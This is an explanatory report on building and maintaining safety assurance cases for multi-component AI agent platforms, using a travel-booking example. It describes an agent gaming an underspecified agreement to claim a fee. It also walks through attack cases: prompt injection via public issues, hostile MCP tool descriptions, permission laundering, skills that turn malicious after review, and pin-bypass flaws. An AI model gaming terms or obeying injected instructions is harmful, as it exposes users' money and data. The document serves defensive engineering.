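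AI systems have become good at writing long proofs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean to verify the encryption code of the messaging app Signal, and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review. An agent could plausibly prove facts about a hotel booking too. But DeepMind's agents worked on one fixed program, whereas a booking agent needs a new proof for each call and has to finish it while the room is still available.

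Ciliberto and colleagues call for tests of whether agreements capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs in time, and whether they complete useful work at an acceptable cost. They want results to include both rejected calls and completed tasks, because a system that refuses everything never breaks an agreement. APPA has task completion figures, but PC2 does not yet.

### When the agreement leaves something out

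The Airlock enforces what the parties wrote, which may not be what they meant. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agreement for a family trip that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. An agent could satisfy every term and still book a trip the family can't use.

Their main example has a similar gap. The formulas require a rated hotel for each of three nights, a granted visa, limited spending and a protected passport, but don't mention a city. Unless the booking tool or the hotel ratings rule it out, the agency's agent could book an excellent hotel in a different country each night, prove that it had reached the goal and collect 300 EUR. The family would have no chance to object, because the agreement releases the fee without its approval.

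PC2's flexibility makes such omissions more serious. A policy engine that permits only a few familiar actions may block an unforeseen bad plan simply because it is unusual. The Airlock accepts any action that provably keeps to the agreement, so an agent with its own interests can look for anything the family forgot to specify. Hotel ratings are another weakness, because a hotel could write its description to impress the model that rates it. The proof would establish that the hotel's recorded rating is 8 even if the room were terrible.

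Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest several remedies. An AI assistant could draft the terms, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that satisfy them but look wrong. For example, it might show the family a trip with three hotels in three countries and ask whether that would be acceptable. The parties could also reuse templates that others have already reviewed. For ratings, they could test the model on borderline and misleading descriptions, specify in advance what evidence it may see, and keep its first rating so that the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one.

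These precautions are sensible, but they don't remove the objection. The assistant can show the family only the strange outcomes it thinks of, and the family has to recognise what is wrong with them. A proof of adequacy doesn't remove the objection either, because the proof takes the definition of Safe as given. Ciliberto and colleagues say that developing and validating these arrangements is outside the scope of their work, so there is no evidence yet on how many omissions the assistant would catch.

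The objection is weaker for some claims than for others. "Nobody except the consulate receives the passport" is short, many families would want the same wording, and a reviewer can think through most of the ways it might go wrong. "The agency has arranged the trip" depends on many details that the family would notice only if they were missing. An operator could use proofs for the spending and passport claims and have a person decide whether to release the fee. PC2 allows this, since the parties can appoint a human reviewer in place of a model. The agency would then have to trust the reviewer to be fair, and the family would have to wait for a verdict.

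Ciliberto and colleagues derive their guarantees for one agent under one agreement. The travel platform has an itinerary skill and a payment company as well as an agent, and its two claims must hold for all three together.

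## Combining several components in one argument

Suppose the travel platform adds a second payment company because some hotels don't accept the first. Each company guarantees that it will charge the family at most 2,000 EUR for the trip. Both can meet this guarantee while the family pays 4,000 EUR, and no test of either company would find a fault. The platform's claim is about total spending, but each guarantee covers only one company's charges.

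Lower caps solve the problem. Let a1 and a2 be the amounts the two companies charge, b1 and b2 their caps, and B the whole budget. Ciliberto and colleagues use this argument for two providers:

- if a1 ≤ b1, a2 ≤ b2 and b1 + b2 ≤ B, then a1 + a2 ≤ B.

Caps of 1,200 and 800 EUR keep total charges within 2,000 EUR. Each company can give evidence that its own charges stay within its cap, but only the host can give evidence that the caps together stay within the overall limit (b1 + b2 ≤ B), because neither company knows the other's cap.

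A fixed split is inconvenient, since the family couldn't pay for a 900 EUR hotel through the second company even before spending anything. The host can move money between the caps, but it has to lower the first before raising the second. If it raised the second cap to 1,100 EUR first, the companies could briefly charge 2,300 EUR between them. It also can't move money that the first company could still charge under an earlier instruction.

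### Two harmless permissions that allow a leak

The passport claim can fail in a similar way. Suppose one skill is allowed to read the passport to fill in the visa form but has no network connection, and another can send messages to hotels but has no access to the passport. Neither skill can leak the passport number alone. But the platform's agent reads the first skill's output and writes the second skill's input. If a hotel asks for guest details, the agent may copy the passport number into the reply, even though every call passes its permission check. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "permission laundering".

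Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version. Let cl(A) be everything a system can eventually do if it starts with the capabilities in A. If a leak requires both reading the passport and sending messages, then:

- leak ∉ cl({read}) and leak ∉ cl({send}), but leak ∈ cl({read, send}).

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Spera concludes that validating components individually gives no formal guarantee about the whole system. This is right if the validation covers only what each component can do by itself. But assurance contracts also include assumptions, which the operator can check when it combines the components.

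An approved list of components can't replace that check. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no list can contain both members of every safe pair without also containing an unsafe pair. Suppose two document readers each hide the passport number in a different code, and two messaging tools each decode one of the codes and publish the result. Reader 1 is harmless with messenger 2, and reader 2 is harmless with messenger 1, so all four belong on the list. But reader 1 and messenger 1 together leak the passport number. The operator could leave out both messengers, but would then lose the safe combinations too.

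In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) estimated how common risky pairs of skills are on ClawHub. They inferred each skill's capabilities from patterns in its text and code, and defined ten dangerous combinations, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Of 1,520 skills, 651 had none of these combinations on their own. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and 22.25% of the pairs matched at least one combination. A person reviewed 200 of these matches with help from two language models, and after weighting, 18.2% were real risks. This suggests that about 4% of the pairs are risky, if multiple matches in the same pair tend to be right or wrong together.

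A risky pair of skills doesn't necessarily cause harm. In another test, the team asked six models to download and run a program, and varied only the skills available. The models complied in 17 of 18 runs with no skills installed and in 11 of 18 with a risky pair. The explicit request and the choice of model mattered more than the skills.

In many attacks, the user never asks for the harmful action. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two skills that ClawHub had marked as clean. One reads issues on the software platform GitLab, and the other installs and runs projects. An attacker posts a public issue containing instructions. The agent reads the issue through the first skill, then uses the second to run the attacker's project. The paper's tool, KnotScryer, searched 13,598 clean skills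 and found 612 dangerous chains, which worked in about 79% of trials on average. The tool selected these chains because they looked workable, so the 79% figure doesn't apply to skills chosen at random.

KnotScryer links two skills only if the second accepts the kind of data the first produces, the agent can see the first skill's output, and the agent controls the second's input. This suggests that the document skill could protect the passport number by sending the visa form straight to the consulate and returning only "delivered" or "not delivered". The agent would then never see the number and couldn't pass it on.

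### Limiting where combined data can go

Sometimes the agent does need to see private data. ChainCaps, the system that Jiang and colleagues built, gives each piece of data a set of actions that the agent may still take with it, such as showing it to the user or sending it to a particular address. When a tool t combines inputs x1 to xk into an output y, the permitted actions are:

- B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x1) ∩ … ∩ B(xk).

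Pass(t) is the most that the tool's manifest allows for the tool's output. Suppose the agent may share the passport with the family or the consulate, and the hotel's question with the family or the hotel. A reply that draws on both may go only to the family, so ChainCaps would block the agent from sending it to the hotel. APPA's labels combine in much the same way, but they record who may read the data and how trustworthy it is.

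Across 82 tasks and five models, ChainCaps reduced the attack success rate from 25–68%, depending on the model, to at most 4.8%. Agents still completed at least 96% of the harmless tasks. The remaining successful attacks mostly used routes that ChainCaps couldn't fully observe, such as writing a script and running it later.

These results depend on accurate manifests. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts had written the manifests. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3% of attacks and prevented half of the harmless tasks from finishing. If the messaging skill's manifest doesn't declare that the skill sends data, the system may not check the message. An operator that cites ChainCaps in its case therefore needs evidence that somebody competent wrote or reviewed the manifests.

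### When separate guarantees carry over

Proof-Carrying Contracts (PC2) has a theorem about when an operator can reuse proofs for separate parts, called capability modules. Each module packages some tools with models of what they can do and a definition of what their records mean. Let Cov_k be the coverage condition that module k's models include every change that can occur, and let Fid_k be the fidelity condition that its records stay correct.

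Now consider an operation on the combined system, which usually uses one module while the others wait. Let w and s be the world and the records before a change, and w′ and s′ the same after it. Ê describes the changes that the operation can really cause, and Ê_k describes the changes that the proofs for module k allowed for, including while it waits. The modules are compatible if, for every operation:

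- Ê(w, s, w′, s′) implies Ê_k(w_k, s_k, w′_k, s′_k) for every k.

If this holds, and each combined operation consists of one operation from every module (waiting counts as one), Theorem 6 states that:

- Cov_1 and … and Cov_n imply coverage for the whole system;
- Fid_1 and … and Fid_n imply fidelity for the whole system.

If modules are compatible, each module's proofs cover its share of any change that a combined operation can cause. The module's model therefore includes that share, and its records stay correct. Since every module's records stay correct, so do the system's. An operator with payment and booking modules can then keep both sets of proofs and check only that the modules are compatible.

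Modules with separate records can still be incompatible, because the records may describe things that the modules share. The proofs for the payment module assume that only its own routine sends instructions to the payment company, and that it enters each one in the ledger first. Suppose the booking tool uses the family's saved card to place a 200 EUR deposit. This leaves the payment ledger unchanged, but the payment company now has an instruction that isn't in the ledger, so fidelity fails.

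Some overlap between operations is harmless. For example, a hotel might make a charge under an earlier payment instruction while the agent is making another booking. The payment proofs still apply if they allowed for charges during waiting periods. If two operations run at the same time and one finishes first, its proofs must also cover the time until the other finishes.

The operator has more to check when it adds an operation that spans two modules. Ciliberto and colleagues use the example of a purchase routine that obtains a booking confirmation, issues the payment and records both in a new register. The operator has to show that:

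- the existing tools still cause only the changes that their proofs allowed for, and don't alter the new register;
- the existing tools keep the register's entries true, even while they wait;
- the purchase routine satisfies coverage and fidelity for all the records together.

The second check is easy to overlook, because a hotel's cancellation can make an entry false even though no tool has changed it.

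Theorem 6 also doesn't establish adequacy, the condition that the world is safe whenever the records are correct and the terms are satisfied. In the budget example, b1 + b2 ≤ B concerns both companies, so the operator has to argue for it separately. Because the theorem assumes that the modules' descriptions don't overlap, it doesn't directly cover two modules that draw on the same bank account. The operator would first have to treat the account as one module or divide the money between the two modules.

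### The Composable Assurance Framework

Much of the evidence about AI components consists of scores, which are harder to combine than proofs. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a paper from the AAAI-26 conference, proposes a format for these scores and rules for computing new ones when a component changes or joins a larger system. Each safety assertion in the Composable Assurance Framework has six fields:

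| Field | Example for an image classifier |
|---|---|
| Property | Robustness to a certain kind of attack |
| Description | An explanation in ordinary language |
| Metric | Accuracy under a named attack of a stated strength |
| Value | 0.85 |
| Evidence | A hash of the model and a link to the test log |
| Context | The model's architecture, dataset and software version |

The hash ties the score to one exact file. Software can then combine assertions under three rules. Propagation computes a new assertion when somebody changes a component, aggregation combines the assertions of several components, and dependency makes one assertion valid only if others are valid.

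Zhao illustrates the framework with a chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. The original 8,000 documents have an accuracy score of 0.95, and the developers add 2,000 with a score of 0.80. Propagation takes a weighted average:

- (0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92.

Under a dependency rule, the search model's test results count only if the model's training finished properly. After release, a monitor detects that the chatbot's factual error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. The system alerts the engineers when the rate exceeds 3% and reinstalls the previous version when it exceeds 4%, so it does both.

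The example shows how quickly software could update such a case. But 0.92 is the accuracy of the documents, and the accuracy of the chatbot's answers could differ. If most customers asked about subjects in the new documents, the relevant accuracy would be closer to 0.80. Automatic calculation saves work only if somebody has first shown that the rule for combining the figures is right for the property being measured.

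### Why the minimum can be too high

Zhao suggests that when two models vote on an answer, a conservative rule might be to give the pair the lower of their scores. If the models score 0.8 and 0.6 for robustness, the pair gets 0.6. An operator might also apply this rule to other pairs of components, where it may not be suitable.

Suppose a trip goes well only if the itinerary skill and the booking agent both succeed. The skill succeeds on 80% of trips and the agent on 60%. If their failures are independent, both succeed on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of trips. If they never fail on the same trip, 20% + 40% = 60% of trips have a failure, and only 40% go well. The rate reaches 60% only if the booking agent also fails on every trip where the itinerary skill fails. The lower of the two success rates is the best possible result for the whole trip, so it is not a safe lower bound.

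For two voting models, 0.6 can be justified. If a fair coin decides whenever they disagree, their combined answer is right 70% of the time, regardless of how their mistakes overlap. The rule doesn't extend to votes among three or more models. Three models that are each right on 60% of yes-or-no questions could have a correct majority on only 40%. This happens if all three are right on that 40% and exactly one is right on each of the other questions.

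Taking the minimum is also safe if either component can do the job alone, or if one fails only when the other does. It can make sense for grades that aren't success rates, such as APPA's trust levels.

When every component has to succeed, the operator can add the components' failure rates to get an upper bound for the whole system, whether or not the failures are independent. The doubt left by testing each component also adds up. If 300 clean runs of each component support a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the operator can claim a failure rate of at most 2% for a pair, but with only 90% confidence. Keeping 95% confidence in the 2% bound would take about 370 clean runs of each component. With twelve components and 300 clean runs of each, the bound would be 12% and the guaranteed confidence only 40%.

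### Components that share a model

Many providers build on the same few language models, so their components may fail on the same tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they share a developer or base architecture. On one benchmark, two related Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

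Choosing models from different companies may not help much. The same study found that when a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, though the models have no publicly known connection. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Neither study tested agents that book hotels, so an operator can't use these figures as failure rates for its own components, but they are a good reason not to assume that components fail independently.

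Shared failures do the most damage when one component is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose a booking agent and a checker each fail on 1% of trips. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of trips. With a correlation of r, the rate is:

- 0.01² + r × 0.01 × 0.99.

If r were 0.77, the agent and the checker would both fail on about 0.77% of trips, 77 times as often as under independence, and the checker would prevent less than a quarter of the agent's failures. When two components both have to succeed, by contrast, overlapping failures mean fewer spoiled trips. But a bad model update could also break several components on the same night.

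The operator can find some of these connections by comparing the model versions in the component cases. Where possible, the checker should be a conventional program, which won't misread a hotel's offer in the same way as the agent.

### Components that share an agent's context

Components can also interfere with each other through the text that the platform's agent reads. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol doesn't isolate servers from each other by default. A malicious weather server could hide an instruction in its tool descriptions, as in line jumping, and make the agent add a hidden recipient to every email, even though the email server works as its provider promised.

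Components can interfere with each other even without an attacker or a mistake by the model. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports that when two servers had a tool with the same name, the coding application Cursor always called the one that came first in its list, even when the model had chosen the other. If both payment companies offered a tool called "pay", the platform could send a charge to the wrong one and exceed its cap. The host should therefore identify every tool by its server as well as its name, and record which server ran the call.

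The risk seems to grow with the number of servers. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) tested setups in which an attacker controlled one server. Attacks succeeded slightly less than half the time when that server was the only one, and more than three quarters of the time when it was one of five. Instructing the model not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation reduced cross-server attacks only from about 61% to 47%.

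*SkillFuzz* (2026) points out that a model reads all its active skills as a single context, so together they may lead to actions that none of them describes. Testing every combination isn't practical, because twenty skills form 190 pairs but more than a million possible sets. If the travel agency tested its booking agent with no other components connected, its 300 clean runs don't show what the agent will do when it also receives text from the itinerary skill.

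The operator can reduce the number of combinations by letting the agent load only the components that a task needs. The operator can also run each component with a separate copy of the agent that returns only values in a fixed format, as APPA does with untrusted websites. Checks for the most important claims are better placed outside the agent, where text from a component can't influence them.

### The case for the travel platform

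The operator can now assemble a short case for its two claims. The family's total commitments must stay within 2,000 EUR, including taxes that hotels collect on arrival, and only the consulate may ever receive the passport. The host sets aside 100 EUR for those taxes and caps the payment companies at 1,200 and 700 EUR. It keeps the passport on a separate machine that can contact only the consulate.

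| Claim | Basis | Support | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limits in all payment instructions total at most 1,900 EUR | Enforced limit | Review and tests of the budget program | The program misses an instruction when it retries |
| Only the host can instruct the payment companies | Enforced limit | The signing key never leaves the host | An old email contains the family's card number |
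| Neither company charges more than an instruction's limit | Provider guarantee | Both companies' component cases | A company adds a fee after the booking |
| The agency makes no booking without an instruction from the host | Provider guarantee | The agency's component case | The agent promises a hotel payment on arrival |
| Taxes on arrival are at most 100 EUR | Test evidence | 300 trips drawn at random from past requests, all within 100 EUR | A city introduces a new tax |
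| The passport machine sends the file only to the consulate | Enforced limit | Firewall settings and attempts to get around them | Someone changes the consulate's address |
| No component can read the passport | Enforced limit | The machine returns only "delivered" or "not delivered" | The family attaches a copy to an email that the host forwards |
| The consulate keeps the passport to itself | Assumption | None | The consulate shares it with a contractor |

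The first five rows support the spending claim. If the enforced limits work and the providers keep their guarantees, spending can exceed 2,000 EUR only when taxes exceed 100 EUR. The operator can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that spending exceeds 2,000 EUR on at most 1% of trips like those in the sample. To make a claim without a failure rate, the operator could accept only hotels that include all taxes in the price, but it would then rely on another guarantee.

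The booking agent's own test results aren't in the table. They help predict how often the host will refuse a booking, but the spending claim doesn't depend on them. Similarly, neither claim depends on whether the booking agent and the itinerary skill use the same model, or on whether one component's text misleads the platform's agent. Both would matter a great deal if the operator also claimed that the family would enjoy the trip.

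The enforced limits could still fail together. If the budget program and the signing service ran on one computer, an attacker who took it over would defeat the limits in the first two rows at once. The same attack wouldn't expose the passport, as long as the host can't change the passport machine's settings.

The agency's promise is the weakest support for the spending claim. Its agent runs on the agency's machines and negotiates with hotels directly, so the host can't stop it from agreeing to a bill that arrives next month. The operator could move the agent into a sandbox and let it reach hotels only through a booking tool the host controls. If the agency refuses, the operator can narrow the claim to payments that go through the platform, but the narrower claim would cover less than the family asked for.

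## Keeping the case valid when components change

The travel platform's case describes its components as they were when the operator assembled the case. A scan result applies only to the files that were scanned, and 300 clean bookings are evidence only about the agent, model and instructions that produced them. If any of these changes, the evidence about it no longer applies, even though the test log may still be an accurate record of the earlier version.

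The operator can check a new version when a provider submits it, but remote servers and models can change without a submission. A skill can also tell the agent to follow instructions on a web page, and that page can change without a submission too. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the description of an assured system include how the system can change during the period the safety claim covers. Three cases from 2026 show changes that such a description could easily omit.

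### Three changes that got past review

In June, the security company AIR tested whether a skill could turn harmful after passing review. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs the test from AIR's report and the public record on GitHub. The skill helped users design a web page. It contained no malicious code, but it told the agent to follow setup instructions on an outside page. AIR owned that page and rewrote it after marketplaces had accepted the skill.

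*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe. The rewritten page only collected the user's email address. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but that is the company's own figure, and Hoppe points out that AIR sells security products.

The test disproved the assumption that the reviewed files contain every instruction the agent will follow. A hash of the skill would have stayed the same throughout. A more careful reviewer might also have missed the problem, because the only thing wrong was who owned the page and, as Hoppe explains, the same instructions would be good practice for a new software tool.

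Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a real attack that also relied on a delay. An attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a lookalike name. By 5 July, the copies were on skills.sh, a public registry owned by the software company Vercel. They were harmless at first and gained installations. On 11 July, the attacker added instructions that led agents to run software for stealing passwords and keys.

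Zenity Labs noticed the skills on 1 August. Vercel and Microsoft removed them within 12 hours of its report, 22 days after the skills turned malicious. The registry had counted more than 1.7 million installations by then, though the number of users is unknown. The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, and defenders spotted both in under two hours. The skills were harder to spot, partly because the harmful instructions were in a secondary file that agents opened only when they needed it.

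The false assumption here was that a listing's history applies to its current content. The listing kept its name and install count when malicious files replaced the clean ones, so the attack would defeat any assurance case that admits a skill by name.

A pin is meant to prevent such a switch by recording the exact version a reviewer approved, so that the agent keeps loading that version whatever the publisher does later. In September, AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how four coding agents handled pins. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned version but did not check that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code while the pin still looked intact. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so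 the new code could reach existing users even if they did nothing.

AIR demonstrated the flaw on all four agents and told their makers in June. Anthropic fixed Claude Code and OpenAI fixed Codex. By the time of the September reports, Microsoft hadn't fixed GitHub Copilot, and Google had retired Gemini CLI instead of fixing it. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub said its own site blocks the technique, and that the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other sites. A marketplace can't solve the problem alone, because the agent makes the final choice of code.

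Plugin4Shell invalidated the assumption that the running version is the recorded one. An operator could have reviewed every file and pinned the right version, and still been wrong about what its agent was running. The attacker would need control of the repository, but AIR says it found 925 skills in active use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers.

### How long a changed component can act

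Operators can detect component changes in several ways. These methods differ in what triggers the host's check and in how long a changed component can act before the host responds.

| Mechanism | Trigger | What the host does | How long a changed component can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content hash or verified pin | The host is about to load the component | Computes the hash of the files and refuses a mismatch | Not at all if the hash covers the change; otherwise indefinitely |
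| Fresh attestation | The last attestation is too old | Requests a new one and stops calls if the software differs | Until the last attestation expires |
| Short-lived lease | The agent requests a protected call | Obtains permission for that call only | Up to the maximum age of the check behind the lease |
| Drift monitoring | A measurement crosses a threshold | Suspends the component or reduces its rights | Until enough failures accumulate |
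| Staged rollout | The provider announces a new version | Gives the version a few tasks before the rest | Until the stage ends, but only on those few tasks |
| Revocation | Someone reports a harmful component | Blocks it, cancels its keys and deletes its copies | Until the report reaches every host |

For installed code and skills, the host should compute the hash after the download, from the files the agent will run and any files someone has added. It should then load the component from a copy that cannot change between the check and loading. Red Hat's (2026) advice on securing Claude Code plugins warns of updates with neither a pin nor a hash, where reinstalling a plugin installs whatever is on its main branch at that moment.

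A publisher's signature cannot replace the hash, because a harmful update can also carry a valid signature. One of Aun and colleagues' test cases is a signed release whose only change is a compromised dependency. An operator that accepts every package with the right signature has in effect approved all the publisher's future versions.

A hash of the skill wouldn't have detected the change to AIR's rewritten page. The operator could copy such a page into the skill's folder so that the hash covers it, then stop the agent from opening the original. But the copy would go out of date, and a pinned component also misses security fixes until someone approves a new version.

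### Fresh attestation and leases

The operator can't hash the files on the payment company's server, but it can keep requesting attestations after admission. If the host accepts each attestation for an hour and the company changes its software one minute after a check, the new version can run for 59 minutes before the host asks again. Changes made at random times would go unnoticed for half an hour on average, but an attacker who knows the schedule can make a change just after a check and go unnoticed for almost the full hour.

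Gaire and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials for MCP and a new authorisation for every request. These measures limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. They don't reveal a change in a server's software, because the changed server can receive new credentials as easily as the original could.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ACLE-MCP*, combine the two ideas in a lease, a short-lived permission for one narrow call that depends on a recent check of the server's software. For a 650 EUR hotel payment, the process would be:

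1. The host states the limits of the call, such as the tool, the hotel and the maximum amount.
2. A verifier checks which software is running on the payment server and signs the result with the time.
3. An issuer combines this result with the user's authorisation in a lease that only the host can use.
4. A gate in front of the payment software checks the lease and the age of the result, lets the payment through and marks the lease as used.

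The gate allows a call only if three conditions hold:

- the user has authorised access, and the expected software passed a recent check, and the call is within the lease's limits.

Low-risk calls, such as reading a list of prices, can skip the lease if both the host and the provider allow it. If their policies conflict, the gate blocks the call.

Ding and colleagues tested how recent the check has to be by simulating software changes between the check and the call. When the gate accepted results up to 50 milliseconds old, it blocked every call made after a change. With a limit of 500 milliseconds it blocked 60%, and with 5,000 milliseconds it blocked none. These percentages depend on the delays the team chose, so an operator can't conclude that 50 milliseconds is enough. But they show why checking the software only at connection gives little protection later. In a separate test, removing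 the freshness check let 20 of 190 attacks through, while the full system blocked them all.

The extra checks added little delay to normal calls, raising the 95th percentile from 12.2 to 15.3 milliseconds. This was measured in a local simulation, however, and real attestation hardware could be slower. Most of the attestation in the experiments was also simulated, and Ding and colleagues wrote the attacks themselves.

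The travel platform couldn't introduce leases alone, because the gate has to be on the provider's side and impossible to bypass. The payment company would have to install it, and the operator would have to trust whoever controls it. Leases also miss any change that the verifier doesn't measure. If the payment company keeps its fee in a database that the verifier doesn't check, the fee could rise to 6% while every lease remained valid.

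### Watching for drift and releasing in stages

When no mechanism measures the software, the operator can monitor the component's behaviour instead. The host already refuses bookings that would exceed the budget, so counting these refusals takes little extra work. The refusals do no harm, and a rise in their number is a warning that the booking agent has changed.

Suppose the agent normally proposes an unaffordable booking 1% of the time, and the host suspends it if a batch of 100 bookings contains four or more of these. An unchanged agent would trigger a false alarm in 1.8% of batches. If a new model raised the rate to 5%, the first full batch would trigger the alarm 74% of the time. If the rate rose only to 2%, each batch would trigger it 14% of the time, so the operator would wait about seven batches on average, or two weeks on a platform with 50 bookings a day.

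Counting failures also gives little protection against a deliberate attacker, who may need only one booking to do harm. A monitor like Metere's can at least respond to a single changed tool definition.

If the provider announces a new version, the operator can limit the damage by giving it 100 bookings before the rest. A version that fails 5% of the time would cause about five failures in the first 100 bookings, compared with 500 in 10,000. The chance of seeing no failures in the first 100 would be only 0.6%. The operator should choose refundable bookings for this test and have somebody watch them.

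Staging works only if the fault appears early. The cloned Paperclip skills were harmless for six days after they appeared on the registry, so they would have passed a trial of a few days. Staging also requires the old and new versions to be available at the same time, which the operator can't arrange if a remote provider replaces one with the other.

### The limits of revocation

When someone discovers that a component is harmful, the host has to stop using it. Removing it from a marketplace isn't enough. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that people who had already installed the malicious cloned skills remained at risk until they deleted them by hand. Zenity Labs adds that copies may still exist in other repositories.

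Website certificates have the same weakness. Kudelski Security describes eight certificates whose private keys anyone could work out from public information. The issuer revoked them a day after a researcher reported the problem, but many programs never check for revocations and could still trust them.

Leases are safer than revocations when a message fails to reach the host, because a host that receives no renewal has to stop when its lease expires. An operator can apply the same principle to admission by requiring regular renewal of each component's approval.

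Neither method undoes what the component has already done. After a revocation, the operator should review everything the component did since its evidence was last valid. For the cloned skills, that would mean reviewing 22 days of activity. Zenity Labs advises replacing any credentials the malware could have accessed, unless the operator can rule out that it ran.

### Dynamic safety cases

In a dynamic safety case, measurements from the running system update or withdraw the claims. The operator attaches a condition to each piece of evidence, such as "the agent still uses this model" or "the last attestation is less than a minute old", and software keeps checking it. Let v_i(t) mean that the condition on evidence i holds at time t. If a claim needs n pieces of evidence, then:

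- the claim has support at time t only if v_1(t) and … and v_n(t).

When a claim loses its support, every claim that depends on it also loses support, unless another argument is enough to support the dependent claim. For example, if the payment company's attestation expires, the operator can no longer claim that charges stay within their limits, and so can no longer support the claim about total spending.

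Some measurements should change only the figure in a claim. For example, one overspend in 300 bookings weakens the bound on the agent's failure rate, but the claim is still usable. If the agent's model changes, the claim should be withdrawn, because the old figure describes a different agent. The operator also has to decide in advance what the platform will do when a claim is weakened or withdrawn, as ConSerts do by defining weaker guarantees. A missing measurement should count as a failed condition. Otherwise, claims would stay in place after their monitor crashed.

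In Barrett and colleagues' draft case for RobotCorp, the fictional robot maker, the claim about the coding agent lasts three months and covers updates during that time. But if RobotCorp changes the configuration, for instance by moving from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 2.6, the updated agent can't merge code into the shared codebase until the company has validated it again. Revalidation deals with changes that RobotCorp knows about, and the three-month limit restricts how long an unnoticed change can undermine the claim.

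Three months may be too long for some components. On a platform with 100 bookings a day, an unnoticed rise in the agent's failure rate from 1% to 5% would mean about 450 failures in 90 days instead of 90. The operator should base each deadline on the harm a changed component could do before then. A payment server therefore needs a shorter deadline than an itinerary skill that can't spend money or read private files.

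Barrett and colleagues list other timing questions about RobotCorp's plan to take down harmful code: the delay between detection and response, growth in the agent's capabilities during the three months, and code already in shipped products. They do not resolve the serious defeater that the AI may act faster than oversight can respond. On the travel platform, a hotel booking that nobody can cancel presents the same problem as shipped code.

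Software can update a claim only if somebody has thought to measure the relevant condition. One of RobotCorp's open defeaters is that continued use of the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways, and Barrett and colleagues don't think more evidence or better arguments can resolve it. A review deadline helps here because it makes people reread the case even when every measurement looks normal.

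### The travel agency replaces its agent's model

Suppose the travel agency moves its booking agent to a newer model and leaves the instructions and tools unchanged. The component case names the old model, so the agency's test evidence expires. The operator goes through the eight claims in its own case.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The limits in all payment instructions total at most 1,900 EUR | Stands | The budget program applies the same check to every agent |
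| Only the host can instruct the payment companies | Stands | The agent has never held the signing key |
| Neither company charges more than an instruction's limit | Stands | The companies' software hasn't changed |
| The agency makes no booking without an instruction from the host | Lapses | The agency tested the old model |
| Taxes on arrival are at most 100 EUR | Lapses | The new model may choose different hotels |
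| The passport machine sends the file only to the consulate | Stands | The firewall doesn't depend on the agent |
| No component can read the passport | Stands | The machine still returns only "delivered" or "not delivered" |
| The consulate keeps the passport to itself | Stands as an assumption | The agent has no part in it |

The whole passport claim still holds, but the spending claim has lost two of its five supports. If the old agent chose the hotels for the 300 sample trips, the result behind the tax claim depends partly on its choices. This is easy to overlook because the tax claim seems to be about cities rather than the agent.

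Claims that rest on enforced limits still hold when the model changes because their arguments don't depend on it. Similarly, Aun and colleagues' isolation proof covers every signed release, including future updates. The operator should still recheck the defeaters for these claims, since a more capable model may be more likely to find and use the card number in an old email. If the operator used the old model to attack the limits, it should repeat the attempts with the new one.

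Under a rule like RobotCorp's, the new agent could search for hotels but not book them. The host can't enforce this rule directly on a remote agent, but it can withhold new customers' names and contact details. The agent can then ask for prices but can't easily make a booking that a family would have to pay for. The host or a person makes the booking instead. For trips in progress, the agent may already have these details, so the agency should keep the old model running for those trips.

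To restore the agent's booking rights, the agency and the operator could take these steps:

1. The agency issues a component case that names the new model.
2. The agency runs 300 new test trips, drawn at random from past requests.
3. The operator asks the hotels about any bookings that the host didn't order, and calculates the arrival taxes for the hotels the agent chose.
4. The operator repeats the prompt injection tests.
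5. The agent makes 100 real bookings under supervision.

The operator can count a test trip as a failure if it has an unauthorised booking or more than 100 EUR in taxes. If all 300 test trips pass, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of similar trips would fail, provided nobody is trying to manipulate the agent. It can't count the old model's 300 clean trips towards this total.

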